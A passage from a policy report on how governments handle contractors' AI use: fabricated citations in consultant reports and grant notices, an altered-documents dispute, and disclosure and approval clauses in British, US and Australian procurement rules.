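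Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) describes the board's decision of 18 August. The board found that the manipulation, if undetected, would have left the department defending itself against a claim inflated by more than US$1.1 million. As a sanction, it dismissed the whole US$4.23 million claim, but it let Venergy's appeal against the termination continue, along with the department's demand for US$1.84 million.

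The evidence that AI was used is much weaker than the evidence that the statements were altered. Venergy's chief executive and its outside accountant both testified that they had not altered them. The chief executive said that a former employee who had helped produce the documents was a proponent of Grok, an AI chatbot. The chief executive also said that this person would have had access to the chief executive's account for Adobe Acrobat, a program for editing PDFs, but did not know whether the person had changed anything. Venergy had not contacted the former employee or investigated internally.

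This testimony shows that a person who liked an AI tool had access to a PDF editor. Covering a table with a white rectangle takes a few seconds in an ordinary editor, and the department itself alleged that someone had hidden the schedules manually. An employee could have used Grok in some way, but the board did not need to settle that to punish the company for the altered papers.

Even if Grok did alter the statements, they were not a deliverable. Venergy's contract was for construction, and the company submitted the statements after the contract had ended, to support a demand for money. A clause requiring approval for AI use in the contracted work, or a warranty that a deliverable contains no fabricated content, would not normally cover them. The tribunal had its own power to sanction misconduct in the case, and possible liability for fraud is a separate matter.

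A larger group of American cases also involves legal filings, which contractors write to win disputes with the government and which the government has not ordered or paid for. In *You Can't Spell Sanction without "A" and "I"*, Moore and Hudson, two lawyers who advise contractors, describe a growing number of sanctions against contractors for filings with AI-generated errors, such as non-existent court cases and inaccurate quotations. The tribunals include the board that heard Venergy's appeal, its counterpart for the armed services, and the Government Accountability Office, which considers complaints from losing bidders.

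The Venergy case is still a useful example of detection. The department's expert compared the statements with earlier records from another source and found that they did not agree. This does not quite fit either route described by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that catching AI-driven fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something "so obviously bad that a human can detect it". Checking against earlier records can still work when AI tools make false documents more convincing, because the tools do not change the records that the government already holds.

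### When officials publish the false sources

Governments also publish invented sources under their own names. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The notices required every grant recipient to teach "body literacy", which the department described as understanding how a healthy body functions. The department supported this idea with seven citations.

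Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued on 14 July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked the citations and reported under oath that two of the articles appeared to be "completely made up". Three other citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles were close to those of articles the same authors had published elsewhere. Those real articles did not support the department's claims. The department had cited one of them on adolescents' decisions, but it was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. The lawsuit did not challenge the remaining two citations.

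Judge Christopher Cooper accepted the substance of this criticism in an opinion of 19 August, quoted in Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). He wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His remark about AI was an inference from the pattern of errors, and he did not identify a tool or who had used it.

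The citations mattered because Congress had reserved 75% of the money for repeating programmes already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the department had made body literacy a condition of that part too. Yet the department acknowledged in its notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. Cooper wrote that the department could choose its own policy on teenage pregnancy but could not impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants.

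Crosscheck attributes the notices to the department and mentions no contractor. If officials wrote them, no procurement rule could have prevented the errors, because there would have been no supplier to make a disclosure, give a warranty or repay a fee. Only outsiders who could challenge the policy in court had a legal remedy, and they had a strong reason to read the footnotes. They obtained an opinion about two months after the notices came out.

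South Africa's draft AI policy is another example from government. In June 2026, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) listed the country among five cases in which AI-generated text or citations had appeared in official or quasi-official documents. A government that sets strict rules for its consultants but none for its own staff still risks publishing the same kind of error. For work done by its staff, it would need internal rules on AI use and a person who checks the references before publication, in place of the contract terms that apply to a supplier.

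### How common are such failures?

The cases involving contractors differ in almost everything that matters for a contract, including whether AI had any part in them.

| Customer | Money involved | What was false | Who found it | Evidence about AI | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian employment department | Fee of about A$440,000 | Invented sources and a court quotation | An academic and a newspaper | Deloitte said AI tools produced the inaccurate citations | Repayment of A$97,587 and a corrected report |
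| Newfoundland and Labrador | Fee of just under C$1.6 million | Invented research papers | A news outlet | Deloitte acknowledged using AI on some citations | Promise of corrected citations; no refund announced by late November 2025 |
| Wellington City Council | Fee of NZ$435,000 | Staff numbers and costs | The council, at least in part | Mayor's allegation, without details | None announced by 3 September 2026 |
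| US Department of Veterans Affairs | Claim of about US$4.23 million | Altered financial statements, not a deliverable | The department's expert | A former employee with access to the files liked Grok | Dismissal of the claim |

Only the first two cases involve fabricated content in a deliverable where the firm has acknowledged using AI on the citations. They show that this can happen even when an experienced client pays a large firm a high price. In Australia, it happened although the firm had trained its staff to check AI output.

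The known cases are weak evidence of how often contractors give governments false content. Australia's federal government awarded 3,397 consultancy contracts in 2024–25, and one known failure among them would be a rate of about 0.03%. But that rate would include only failures that somebody noticed and made public, so the true rate could be many times higher.

A case usually becomes known only if the government publishes the document and someone who knows the field well enough to doubt the footnotes reads them, as Rudge did in Australia. An internal cost study that only six officials see is unlikely to get that scrutiny. Outsiders can also check a citation in a library catalogue, but they need a council's payroll to recount its staff, so the known cases probably overrepresent false references relative to wrong figures.

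The customer may prefer to keep quiet as well, since a bad report reflects on the officials who accepted it. The Australian employment department at first refused to reveal how much Deloitte had repaid. If a department finds an error before publication and the firm corrects it, the public may never find out.

There is some bias in the other direction, because journalists and politicians now suspect AI whenever a consultant's report contains errors. A count of every headline would include Wellington and Venergy and overstate what anyone has established about AI.

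Three of the four cases involve Deloitte, but this is weak evidence that it is more careless than its competitors. It is one of the largest consulting firms, so it would appear often on any list of consultants' mistakes. After the Australian case, reporters also had a reason to look at its other work first. A fair comparison would need the number of reports each firm delivered and an equally thorough check of every report.

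The cases also don't show whether the problem is growing. By July 2025, Deloitte had delivered both of the reports with AI-related citation errors, using tools that are now well out of date. Newer tools that search for sources may produce fewer fabricated citations, but consultants may be using AI for a larger share of each report. The number of news stories also depends on how many people are looking for such errors.

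A government could get a much better estimate by drawing a random sample of the reports it has received, published or not, and checking every reference. The sample would have to be fairly large. If officials checked 100 reports and found no invented sources, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If each of Australia's 3,397 consultancy contracts produced one report, a 3% rate would mean about 100 reports a year with invented sources.

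## Must a contractor tell the government that it used AI?

A contractor usually has to tell the government that it used AI only if the tender or the contract requires it. When the Australian employment department complained that Deloitte had not told it about AI, the department relied on the firm's own policy and cited no contract term. A disclosure rule, which requires a bidder or contractor to tell the government about its use of AI, would have given the department a stronger basis for its complaint. The British government offers its buyers sample questions about AI use but does not require them to ask any. In the United States, the White House lets each agency decide whether to require disclosure, and a clause on AI that took effect in October 2026 exempts most of the AI that consultants use to write reports.

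### Before, during or after the work

A government can ask about AI in the tender, soon after it awards the contract, or when the firm delivers the work. The timing affects what officials can do with the answer and how much the firm knows when it responds.

At the tender stage, the buyer can still choose between firms. If a bidder for a review of a grants programme writes that its analysts will use a chatbot to look for earlier evaluations, the department can ask how the firm will check the results, add a term about checking, or prefer another bidder. But the firm can describe only its plans, and some of the analysts who will do the work may not have joined the project yet. Bidders also have a reason to say little if they expect to lose the contract by disclosing AI use.

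When disclosure comes after award, the contractor typically gives the department a list of its AI tools. Changing firms is difficult by then, but the department can still object to a tool that would send its records to an outside company, and it can plan its own checks around the tools it accepts. The list goes out of date as soon as someone on the team uses a new tool, so the contract needs to require the contractor to report changes.

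Only a statement delivered with the finished report can describe what staff did. An official who reads that the firm used a language model to complete its references knows to check those first, and can do so before accepting the report and paying the last instalment. If the firm prints the statement in the report, outside readers learn the same thing. But the work is finished by the time the official reads the statement, so an official who dislikes the method can only send the report back.

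In the Australian case, Deloitte used AI without approval at the very end of the review. A question in the tender would have revealed this only if Deloitte had planned it months ahead, and a list of tools from the first month would probably have missed it. To learn of it, the government would have needed to require disclosure at delivery or reports of changes as they happened.

A buyer that asks about AI use only once should therefore ask at delivery if it worries most about invented sources. If it worries more about confidential data, it should ask in the tender, because a firm cannot take back records it has already uploaded.

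### Britain's optional questions

The British government's advice on this is Procurement Policy Note 017, or *PPN 017* (2025). It applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies, which work at arm's length from ministers. Other public buyers, such as councils, may choose to follow it. The government first issued the advice in November 2023 and updated its wording in February 2025 to match a new procurement law, without changing the policy.

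Even the bodies the note covers do not have to ask about AI. According to the note, AI is becoming common in the delivery of "non-AI" services. Where a supplier is likely to use it, buyers "may wish to require suppliers to declare this", so that they can consider further checks or changes to the contract. A bidder has to answer only if the buyer puts the question in its tender documents.

An annex to the note contains three sample questions. Two are about the bid. One asks whether the bidder used AI to help with any part of its tender, and the other asks for details of each instance. Both also ask the bidder to confirm that it has checked the AI's output for accuracy. The third is about the work itself. It asks whether AI or machine learning is "used as part of the products/services you intend to provide" and, if so, how the bidder has integrated it into its services.

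Question three matters most for a consultant's report, but its wording is loose enough that two firms with the same working habits could answer it differently. One firm bidding for the grants review could truthfully answer no because its product, a PDF, contains no AI, while another could answer yes and add a paragraph about its in-house assistant. The example in the note does not clarify this, since it concerns the risk that a supplier of video conferencing software might train AI on meeting transcripts.

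Question three also lacks the request for confirmation that accompanies the other two. A department that copied the annex word for word would ask a firm to confirm that it had checked the AI-assisted text in its bid, but not in the report it was bidding to write. A bidder can't confirm that it has checked work it hasn't done yet, but the department could ask how the firm will check it, and ask for the confirmation at delivery.

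Under the note, buyers should use the answers to the sample questions for information only, without scoring them, and should not discriminate against particular suppliers. Bidders therefore have less reason to hide AI use, since disclosing it should not lose them marks. A department that dislikes an answer can investigate further or change the contract, but cannot mark the bid down for it.

Buyers may write and score other questions about AI if these are relevant to the contract and comply with procurement law. A department worried about the accuracy of footnotes could score how each bidder proposes to verify its sources. That would reward careful firms without penalising those that disclose their use of AI.

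### Incidental use in the United States

The main American policy on buying AI is memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It sets rules for the AI systems and services that federal agencies acquire, but excludes AI "used incidentally by a contractor during performance of a contract".

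"Incidental" here means that the AI is optional, however much the firm uses it. If an agency orders a grants review and the firm has a chatbot draft all of it, the use is still incidental, because the agency did not ask for AI and the firm could have done the work without it.

Later in the same memo, Vought predicted that vendors would use more AI in their contract work, sometimes when the agency did not expect it. He therefore told agencies to keep the risks in mind and decide whether any circumstances justify requiring disclosure in a solicitation (the invitation to bid). Agencies must consider such a requirement but may decide against it. In this passage Vought gave them no deadline, no threshold for how much AI use a firm should report, and no sample wording like the British questions.

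The memo's privacy requirements are firmer. Agencies must set policies and contract terms to ensure compliance with privacy rules whenever a contractor uses an AI system that will handle personal information held by the government. It isn't obvious how this fits with the exclusion of incidental use. If an analyst uploads benefit claimants' records to a chatbot, the agency should already have a policy and contract terms for it, whereas it need only have considered whether to ask about the analyst's use of the same chatbot to find academic references.

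### From two drafts to a narrower clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, came closer to requiring contractors to disclose AI use in general in 2026, but then backed away. It put two drafts of clause 552.239-7001 out for comment before adopting a third version.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the contractor to disclose "all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of award, or earlier if the contracting officer, the official with authority over the contract, asked. The contractor also had to say whether anyone had modified those systems to comply with foreign or commercial rules, and to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes.

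On their own, those words cover a consultant's use of a chatbot to produce footnotes. But GSA told its officials to put the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", without defining the phrase, and a contract for a grants review does not obviously qualify. Law firms described the draft's scope differently. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) repeats the undefined phrase, while Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) describes a draft that applied whenever a contractor used AI to perform a GSA contract. The text supports including the clause in a narrow set of contracts but requiring broad disclosure from firms whose contracts contain it.

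GSA published the second draft on 17 June to get feedback before choosing between a quick policy change and a formal regulation, according to its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA now limited the clause to contracts under which a large language model would process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models whose function was "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured".

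This draft kept the duty to disclose. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the federal government, described paragraph (f)(1) in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) as requiring the contractor to identify the language model it used in performing the contract. According to Jenner & Block, contractors also had to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. The deadline of 30 days after award remained only for notice that somebody had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies.

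It is less clear whether the June draft would have covered a consultant's report. GSA defined government data to include anything a language model generates in performing the contract, so a chatbot's answer might count even if the analyst's question contained nothing confidential. Jenner & Block warned that the clause might therefore cover a professional services firm that uses an outside model to prepare deliverables.

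The exception for incidental functions supports the opposite reading, because an agency that orders a grants review would order it whether or not language models existed. But Crowell & Moring noted that GSA had not defined the exception. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, predicted significant duties for firms that use language models "for the primary purpose of performance", a phrase that might cover a consultancy that drafts most of a report with AI. The exception more naturally covers ordinary consultancy, but a cautious contracting officer could have decided otherwise.

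The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to remove the doubt by exempting AI tools that a firm uses to produce a professional services deliverable, unless the contract requires the firm to deliver AI or use a government-specified tool. The coalition's members had a commercial interest in a narrow clause, but they were right that this one fitted consultancy badly. GSA had designed much of it for companies that run AI systems on the government's behalf. One provision restricted human access to government data, which the clause defined to include the model's output. Taken literally, this could have prevented consultants from reading the answers they had asked for, and the coalition asked GSA to clarify whether people could still review output for accuracy.

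It also objected to a provision on audit logs, fearing that all staff would have to record each use of a chatbot. It called this unworkable and argued that naming the model was enough. That may be true if the concern is where government data goes, but a name is not much help with false footnotes. An official who sees ChatGPT on a list cannot tell whether the firm used it to translate an interview or to find case law.

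GSA issued the final text of the clause in the autumn, after more than 75 comments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. It does not cover tools that contractors use internally, without delivering them to the government or giving it access, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from Wiley, calls the clause "self-deleting" where a contractor uses language models only within its own systems, because it then has no effect even if it appears in the contract.

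| Version | Contracts it was meant for | A consultant who uses a chatbot on a report |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Those for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" (undefined) | Must disclose the tool if the contract contains the clause |
| June 2026 draft | Those under which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Probably exempt as incidental, but GSA left the term undefined |
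| Clause in effect since 19 October 2026 | Those under which the government buys AI | Exempt if the tool stays inside the firm, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |

The final clause, which applies in December 2026, is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's purchasing regulations that operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of standing contracts with approved suppliers. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another comment period but had set no date by early October.

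If an American agency had ordered Deloitte's Australian review under this clause, the clause would have been strictest about the AI use that the client already knew about. It might have covered the approved tools for analysing code because they ran in the client's own cloud account. It would probably have exempted Deloitte's in-house platform and ChatGPT, which the firm used for the citations and the court summary, because they were internal tools of the firm.

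The exemption is reasonable in a clause about protecting data, and it would be unfair to impose an AI vendor's duties on a firm whose analysts use a chatbot. But the exemption also removes the much lighter duty to disclose that use. An agency that wants to know about AI use in its consultants' reports can still write its own disclosure provision, as Vought suggested. That would work better than having a contracting officer extend the GSA clause to internal tools, which would also impose the clause's rules on data and system changes.

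### How much AI use should a firm report?

An agency that writes its own provision has to decide how much AI use triggers it. Requiring firms to report any use is simple, but the notices soon become useless because everyday software uses AI to suggest phrases, transcribe interviews and summarise search results. If 95 of every 100 firms report using AI, that barely helps officials decide which reports to check. The lists of tools will also look much the same, and people will stop reading them.

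If contractors must report only important uses of AI, they send fewer and shorter notices, but they also have to judge which uses are important. In practice, that judgment may fall to an analyst with a deadline the next morning.

Another possibility is to draw the line by type of software. Vought did this to decide which products count as AI purchases. Ordinary word processing software that uses AI to correct spelling would probably be exempt, but the same kind of software would probably be covered if it was used mainly for its AI functions. This works tolerably well for deciding what an agency is buying but badly for disclosure, because an analyst can use the same chatbot to correct commas and to supply a missing volume number.

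Using AI to format citations is a good test of any disclosure threshold because it sounds trivial. Deloitte classed it among its "publishing related tasks", yet linked it to false references. If contractors had to report any use of AI, Deloitte would have had to mention it, perhaps in a single line that an official could easily have skipped. If they had to report only important uses, Deloitte could have left it out in good faith.

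The Australian Department of Finance exempts its own staff from disclosing AI use in routine drafting if a person has reviewed the text. This is sensible for everyday office work, where labelling every AI-assisted email would achieve nothing. But if the same rule applied to contractors, Deloitte would not have had to disclose using AI for its citations, because formatting references is routine drafting and Deloitte said that its staff had reviewed the output. Nearly every firm will be able to say that someone reviewed the text, which is all the exemption requires for routine drafting.

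A better threshold would depend on what the AI handled. The rule could require the firm to report any use of generative AI that supplied or rewrote a finding, figure, source, quotation or statement of law in the deliverable. It would not cover spelling correction or a transcript that staff used only for their own notes. It would cover Deloitte's work on the citations and its summary of the Amato case, even though staff had asked only for completed citations and a shorter summary, because the tools returned new text and the firm put that text in its report. Analysts would only have to remember whether the references had been through a chatbot, not judge whether the use was important.

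For the grants review, such a notice could be short. It might state that staff used a named tool to complete 140 references, that two people then looked up each reference in a library catalogue or on a journal website, and that staff did not use AI for the cost estimates. An official could test the claim by looking up ten of the references. Deloitte's statement after its Wellington review, that it used "AI-enabled tools where appropriate", is too vague to test.

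This threshold has drawbacks too. The lead consultant would have to ask every analyst and subcontractor how they had used AI, and small firms would find that harder than large ones with a central AI platform. As the tools spread, most reports will probably cross the threshold. The notices would still differ, because each would list the parts of the report that AI had affected.

A firm may also treat disclosure as a defence. If it told the client that AI completed the references, it may argue that the client accepted the risk of errors. The client can prevent this by stating in the contract that disclosure does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the content.

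### Could an official detect undisclosed use?

Unless someone can check a firm's answer, a disclosure rule depends on the firm's honesty and its staff's memory. Software that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text might provide that check, but its usefulness depends on its error rates and on how many firms are hiding their use of AI.

Suppose 1,000 firms each submit a report and say they used no AI, and a hypothetical detector catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the truthful ones. If 200 firms answered falsely, the detector flags 160 of them, along with 40 truthful firms, so one accusation in five is wrong. If only 50 answered falsely, it flags 40 of them and about 48 truthful firms, so most of the accusations are wrong. Officials would not know which situation they were in, because they are still trying to find out how many firms answered falsely.

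A detector's flag might justify asking the firm whether it used AI, but not penalizing it. Even a much better detector would have trouble with a consultant's report, which may run to hundreds of pages by several people. AI may have generated only a few paragraphs, which an editor may have since rewritten in the firm's house style.

AI use is even harder to detect in footnotes, because they have almost no style to analyze. A real reference that a chatbot formats correctly is identical to one typed by a careful person. The AI use that Deloitte linked to its false citations is therefore among the hardest for a detector to catch. A detector would also flag accurate paragraphs that an analyst had only asked a chatbot to polish, and it could not have shown that Deloitte counted some roles twice in the Wellington review.

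Leftover traces of AI use, such as the apparent ChatGPT source labels in Deloitte's July report, can be better evidence than writing style. Anyone can search a document for them in a few seconds, and they have few other explanations. But a firm can delete them just as quickly, so their absence doesn't show that the firm did the work without AI. Citations to non-existent sources also suggest AI use but don't prove it.

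The most direct evidence is in the firm's own records, which may include its staff's prompts and the AI's answers. Unless the contract provides for it, the government may have no right to see them. Outsiders cannot test Deloitte's account of how its staff used AI, for instance, without the prompts. A contract could require the firm to keep its chat histories for a fixed period and hand over the relevant ones in a dispute. This should burden firms less than the logs that the American suppliers objected to, at least where the software already saves the conversations.

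Officials can also ask the firm directly whether it used AI. When the Australian department asked Deloitte to explain the suspect references, the firm replied without mentioning AI. It would have been much harder for Deloitte to leave AI out if the department had asked in writing whether anyone had used generative AI on the references.

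## Can a government control how a contractor uses AI?

A government can only partly control how a contractor uses AI. It can write a contract that forbids AI or allows it only with permission, and treat unauthorised use as a breach. But consultants do most of their work where the government cannot see it, so it will usually learn of a breach from the firm itself or from mistakes in the report. Australia relies on permission more than Britain or the United States, whose general rules leave buyers to decide whether to ask about AI at all. Australia's model terms include an approval clause, which forbids a contractor to use AI unless the government has agreed in writing.

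### The model clauses for services

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published its model AI clauses on 17 March 2025, with legal help from the Australian Government Solicitor. It released them soon after setting up a new panel for technology services, but agencies can adapt them for other contracts, including consultancies. According to *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers can pick the clauses they need without adopting a whole section. Clauses 1.1 to 1.4 are for sellers who use AI while providing a service.

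Clause 1.1 requires a seller that plans to use AI in its work under the contract to tell the buyer and "obtain the Buyer's prior written approval for such use", as quoted in *Australia’s AI Model Clauses* (2025), an article by the French law firm DDG. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the approval is for a particular purpose and the seller has to stay within it. If a department lets a consultancy use a chatbot to summarise interviews for a grants review, the firm would need further approval before using the same chatbot to look for academic studies.

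Clause 1.2 requires the seller to check the quality of the AI's output so that it is accurate and reliable. Under clause 1.3, the seller must keep records of the AI systems it used, how it used them, what data they collected, processed and stored, and which other systems they interacted with. The buyer can ask to see these records.

Clause 1.4 forbids the seller to use any AI system that the buyer has banned, and makes the seller responsible for keeping such systems out of its supply chain. AGS gives DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and Kaspersky, a Russian software company, as examples of what a buyer might ban. The federal government had already ordered its agencies to remove both companies' products from their systems. *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, an alert by the Australian law firm Mallesons, advises buyers to refer in the contract to the Department of Home Affairs' list as updated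 from time to time, so that the ban stays current.

All four clauses are optional. A department that leaves them out without replacing them has no approval rule, and Mallesons warns that the department's suppliers may well be using AI already without its knowledge.

### Consent or refusal on the consultancy panel

The Department of Finance has since put similar terms into the forms for the Management Advisory Services Panel, through which the employment department hired Deloitte, and the People Panel, which supplies individual contractors. In an email to suppliers, later released under freedom-of-information law, the Department of Finance said it had told agencies to use the new forms "from now onwards". The email is undated, but the new forms for the Management Advisory Services Panel date from December 2025.

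When it asks for quotes, an agency now chooses whether to allow AI. The Department of Finance's *Schedule 5* (2025), the request form for the consultancy panel, requires the agency to insert one of two options. If the agency consents to AI, each bidder must say whether it will use any. A bidder that will use AI fills in a table with the names of the systems, their purpose, the extent of use, the government data that would go into them, and the firm's safeguards. If the agency refuses, the firm "must not use any AI Systems" in delivering the services.

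The agency then copies the parts of the table it approves into the order, which makes them binding. The order form, the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), allows the firm to use AI only to the extent set out in the order. The firm must also check the outputs, keep detailed records and hand them over promptly on request. The form bans DeepSeek products by default and leaves space to list others. A firm that discovers a banned system in its work must tell the agency immediately and stop using it. The agency can terminate the contract at once if the firm breaks the rules on banned systems.

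Under the Australian forms, a bidder that says it will not use AI gets the same total ban as one whose client has refused permission. If an analyst later uses ChatGPT for the work, the firm has breached its contract. This is a clever feature, because it makes a false answer riskier. But the suggested criteria for comparing bids include the risks of each firm's proposed AI use, so a bidder that discloses its plans may lose marks, which gives it a reason to say no. The British government, by contrast, tells its buyers not to score answers to its sample questions.

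An agency gains much less control from approving AI use if it accepts vague answers. The form gives "drafting support" and "limited support" as examples of what a bidder might write. A firm with those words in its order could plausibly argue that they covered completing citations, the use Deloitte linked to its invented sources. Before consenting, an agency can ask the bidder to name the tasks, for instance "suggesting earlier evaluations, which an analyst will then read".

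The terms are less optional than the model clauses, though the Department of Finance has not been entirely consistent about this. Notes at the top of both forms state that agencies do not have to use them. Yet the department told agencies in April 2026 that they may place panel orders only on templates made for the panel, and the order template requires one of the two options. In practice, an agency ordering through the panel must either consent or refuse, but is free to choose which.

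Neither the forms nor the department's guides to the panel show how many agencies consent or how many bidders declare AI use. Each order should record the agency's choice, so the government could count these choices.

### The AI Plan's promises

The new panel forms carried out one of two promises about contractors in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025). Katy Gallagher, the minister for finance and the public service, launched the plan on 12 November, about five weeks after the press reported Deloitte's refund. The agency's *Appendix A* set a deadline for each promise. By the end of 2025, firms on the two panels would have to tell agencies about any planned use of AI. In early 2026, the government would add clauses on accountability and transparency to the Commonwealth Contracting Suite, a set of standard federal contracts, and to ClauseBank,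 its online collection of contract terms.

The government kept the first promise on time. It is unclear whether it has issued all the clauses it promised in the second. One of them was to make contractors responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI, according to the Oberon Review, a newspaper. The consultancy panel's order form already has such a term, so a firm hired through that panel is responsible even if the government has not issued the clause.

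The second promise matters more for work bought elsewhere. The Department of Finance lets each department spend at least A$50,000 a year, or 5% of its consultancy budget if that is more, on firms outside the panel. It also forbids the use of Contracting Suite forms for panel orders, so the AI terms for the panel and the Contracting Suite must be maintained separately. A small research firm hired under this allowance would have to seek approval to use AI only if its contract required it.

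The Digital Transformation Agency has also written a complete AI contract, the *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, for agencies that buy an AI system as an online service. It would not fill this gap, because a department that wants a grants review is not buying such a system.

The law firm Lander & Rogers expects questions about planned AI use to become common in federal purchasing beyond the two panels. Gallagher seemed to have something similar in mind when she told reporters that consultants and contractors "would have to abide by the guidance that will be provided centrally".

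### Victoria's advice to its buyers

The state of Victoria gives its buyers much the same choice, but as advice without standard wording. Buying for Victoria, the state government's procurement service, tells them to find out whether suppliers intend to use AI, now or in future. Buyers can prohibit AI use or require bidders to disclose it. If they allow it, they can attach a schedule of permitted uses to the contract and forbid the supplier to introduce new AI without approval.

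Victoria's guidance is more useful than the federal panel forms for contracts that are already running. Buyers can ask to vary an existing contract, or use a right they already have to audit the supplier or request information. Sparke Helmore similarly advises federal agencies to review their current contractors, find out which ones use AI, and consider amending the other contracts to require consent before AI is used. The supplier has to agree to an amendment and may want something in return.

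Buying for Victoria illustrates the risk with an example very close to the Deloitte case. A buyer hires a professional services firm for its skilled staff, receives a report with factual errors and fake references, and later learns that AI hallucinations caused them. The firm did not have approval to use AI to write the report. A schedule of permitted uses would make this a clear breach, but it would not have stopped the buyer from receiving the report.

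Victoria advises buyers to require a way to opt out of new AI or disable it. This term suits software better than reports, because a department can turn off a chatbot that a supplier adds to its payroll system, but has nothing to turn off once an analyst has used AI on a report.

### What permission and record-keeping cost

Mallesons supports requiring suppliers in all contracts for goods and services to notify agencies of AI use. But it warns agencies against copying the model clauses into their contracts "and hoping for the best", because each of the main duties has practical problems.

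Clause 1.1 is broad enough that a consultant needs consent even to use AI for background research. Many of the sources in a footnoted report come from that research, and a non-existent study that a chatbot suggests in the second week can still be in the bibliography at the end. Exempting research would make the clause less burdensome, but it would also exclude one of the riskiest uses of AI. It would be better for the department to approve AI research at the start, on condition that an analyst opens every source before citing it.

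Approving each use separately could also delay a large project. If a team makes ten requests during a review and has to stop for three working days each time while officials respond, it loses six working weeks. Mallesons suggests that an agency could instead approve one system for several uses. The panel forms work roughly this way, with a single approval before the job begins. But officials learn little from a broad approval. They could approve routine uses together and require separate requests only when AI will supply content such as sources or quotations, or will handle confidential records. A consultant would then need few approvals in most reviews, and those would concern the tasks most likely to go wrong.

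Mallesons also expects suppliers to pass on the cost of keeping records. They probably will, and the cost could be considerable for a firm that runs large amounts of data through AI. For a typical report it should be modest, because the firm mainly has to avoid deleting its chat histories. In return, the client can check the firm's account of how it used AI.

The panel's order form requires the firm to keep records of "any data collected, processed and stored by the AI System", which leaves some doubt about whether it must keep prompts and answers. A prompt is data that the system processes, so the natural reading includes it, but a firm could claim that a list of tools and file types is enough. A buyer that wants prompts and answers kept should say so in the contract.

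The objection to clause 1.2 is that quality checks can rarely fix an AI system's inherent unreliability, so a supplier probably cannot guarantee the accuracy of what the system produces. Mallesons itself answers that the supplier can have people check the output and make sure the final product is accurate. For example, if a chatbot invents one reference in 20, an analyst who looks up all 20 can still deliver a correct list. The panel's order form fits this approach because it requires checks on the outputs, which a consultancy can carry out, rather than on the model, which it usually cannot inspect.

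Some suppliers will still resist. Maddocks, another law firm, reports that AI vendors will describe the quality of their products but are generally unwilling to promise it in a contract. Dawson and colleagues consider the model clauses "quite buyer friendly" and expect sellers to ask for changes. They point out that the buyer often supplies the AI's input data, which can make it hard for the seller to check the results or keep full records.

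That is a fair point about Deloitte's code analysis, because the employment department supplied the code, the software licence and the cloud account. It does not apply to the citations, because Deloitte chose the sources and could have checked them without the department's help.

### Subcontractors

A consultancy may hire a university researcher to write a chapter or a small company to transcribe interviews. An approval clause that covers only the consultancy's own staff would not apply to the AI these subcontractors use. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors.

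The Australian terms are stricter on banned systems than on unapproved ones. According to Mallesons, the supply chain in clause 1.4 includes any subcontractor, agent or supplier with a direct or indirect relationship to the seller. The panel's order form similarly requires the firm to keep banned systems out of every part of the supply chain. But its limit on approved AI use covers what "the Service Provider" may do and does not mention subcontractors. If the university researcher uses an unapproved but lawful chatbot, the consultancy could argue that it did not use the chatbot itself. The agency could reply that a subcontractor's work is part of how the consultancy delivers the services. The parties would do better to settle this before signing.

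*Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), a presentation by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, includes a sample clause that forbids the main contractor from letting any subcontractor use AI to process the customer's data or generate outputs without the customer's express approval. HWL Ebsworth contrasts this with a clause that lets the contractor choose its own "tools, systems, processes, and subcontractors". Under that second clause, a customer would have little reason to complain if the contractor used a chatbot.

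Flow-down terms are easier to write than to check. Mallesons notes that government contracts tend to include audit rights, so suppliers will have to work out how to show compliance, which they may not be able to do now. A consultancy can get a signed statement from its transcription company, but that company may rent software from another firm, which may use a third firm's model. DeepSeek is particularly hard to check for because anyone can download its models and build them into a product under another name. The panel's order form bans DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services", but it is debatable whether that covers another company's transcription tool running on a downloaded DeepSeek model.

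An agency worried about this can use the panel's request form to forbid subcontractors entirely, but it then risks losing a specialist the main firm does not employ.

### AI in ordinary office software

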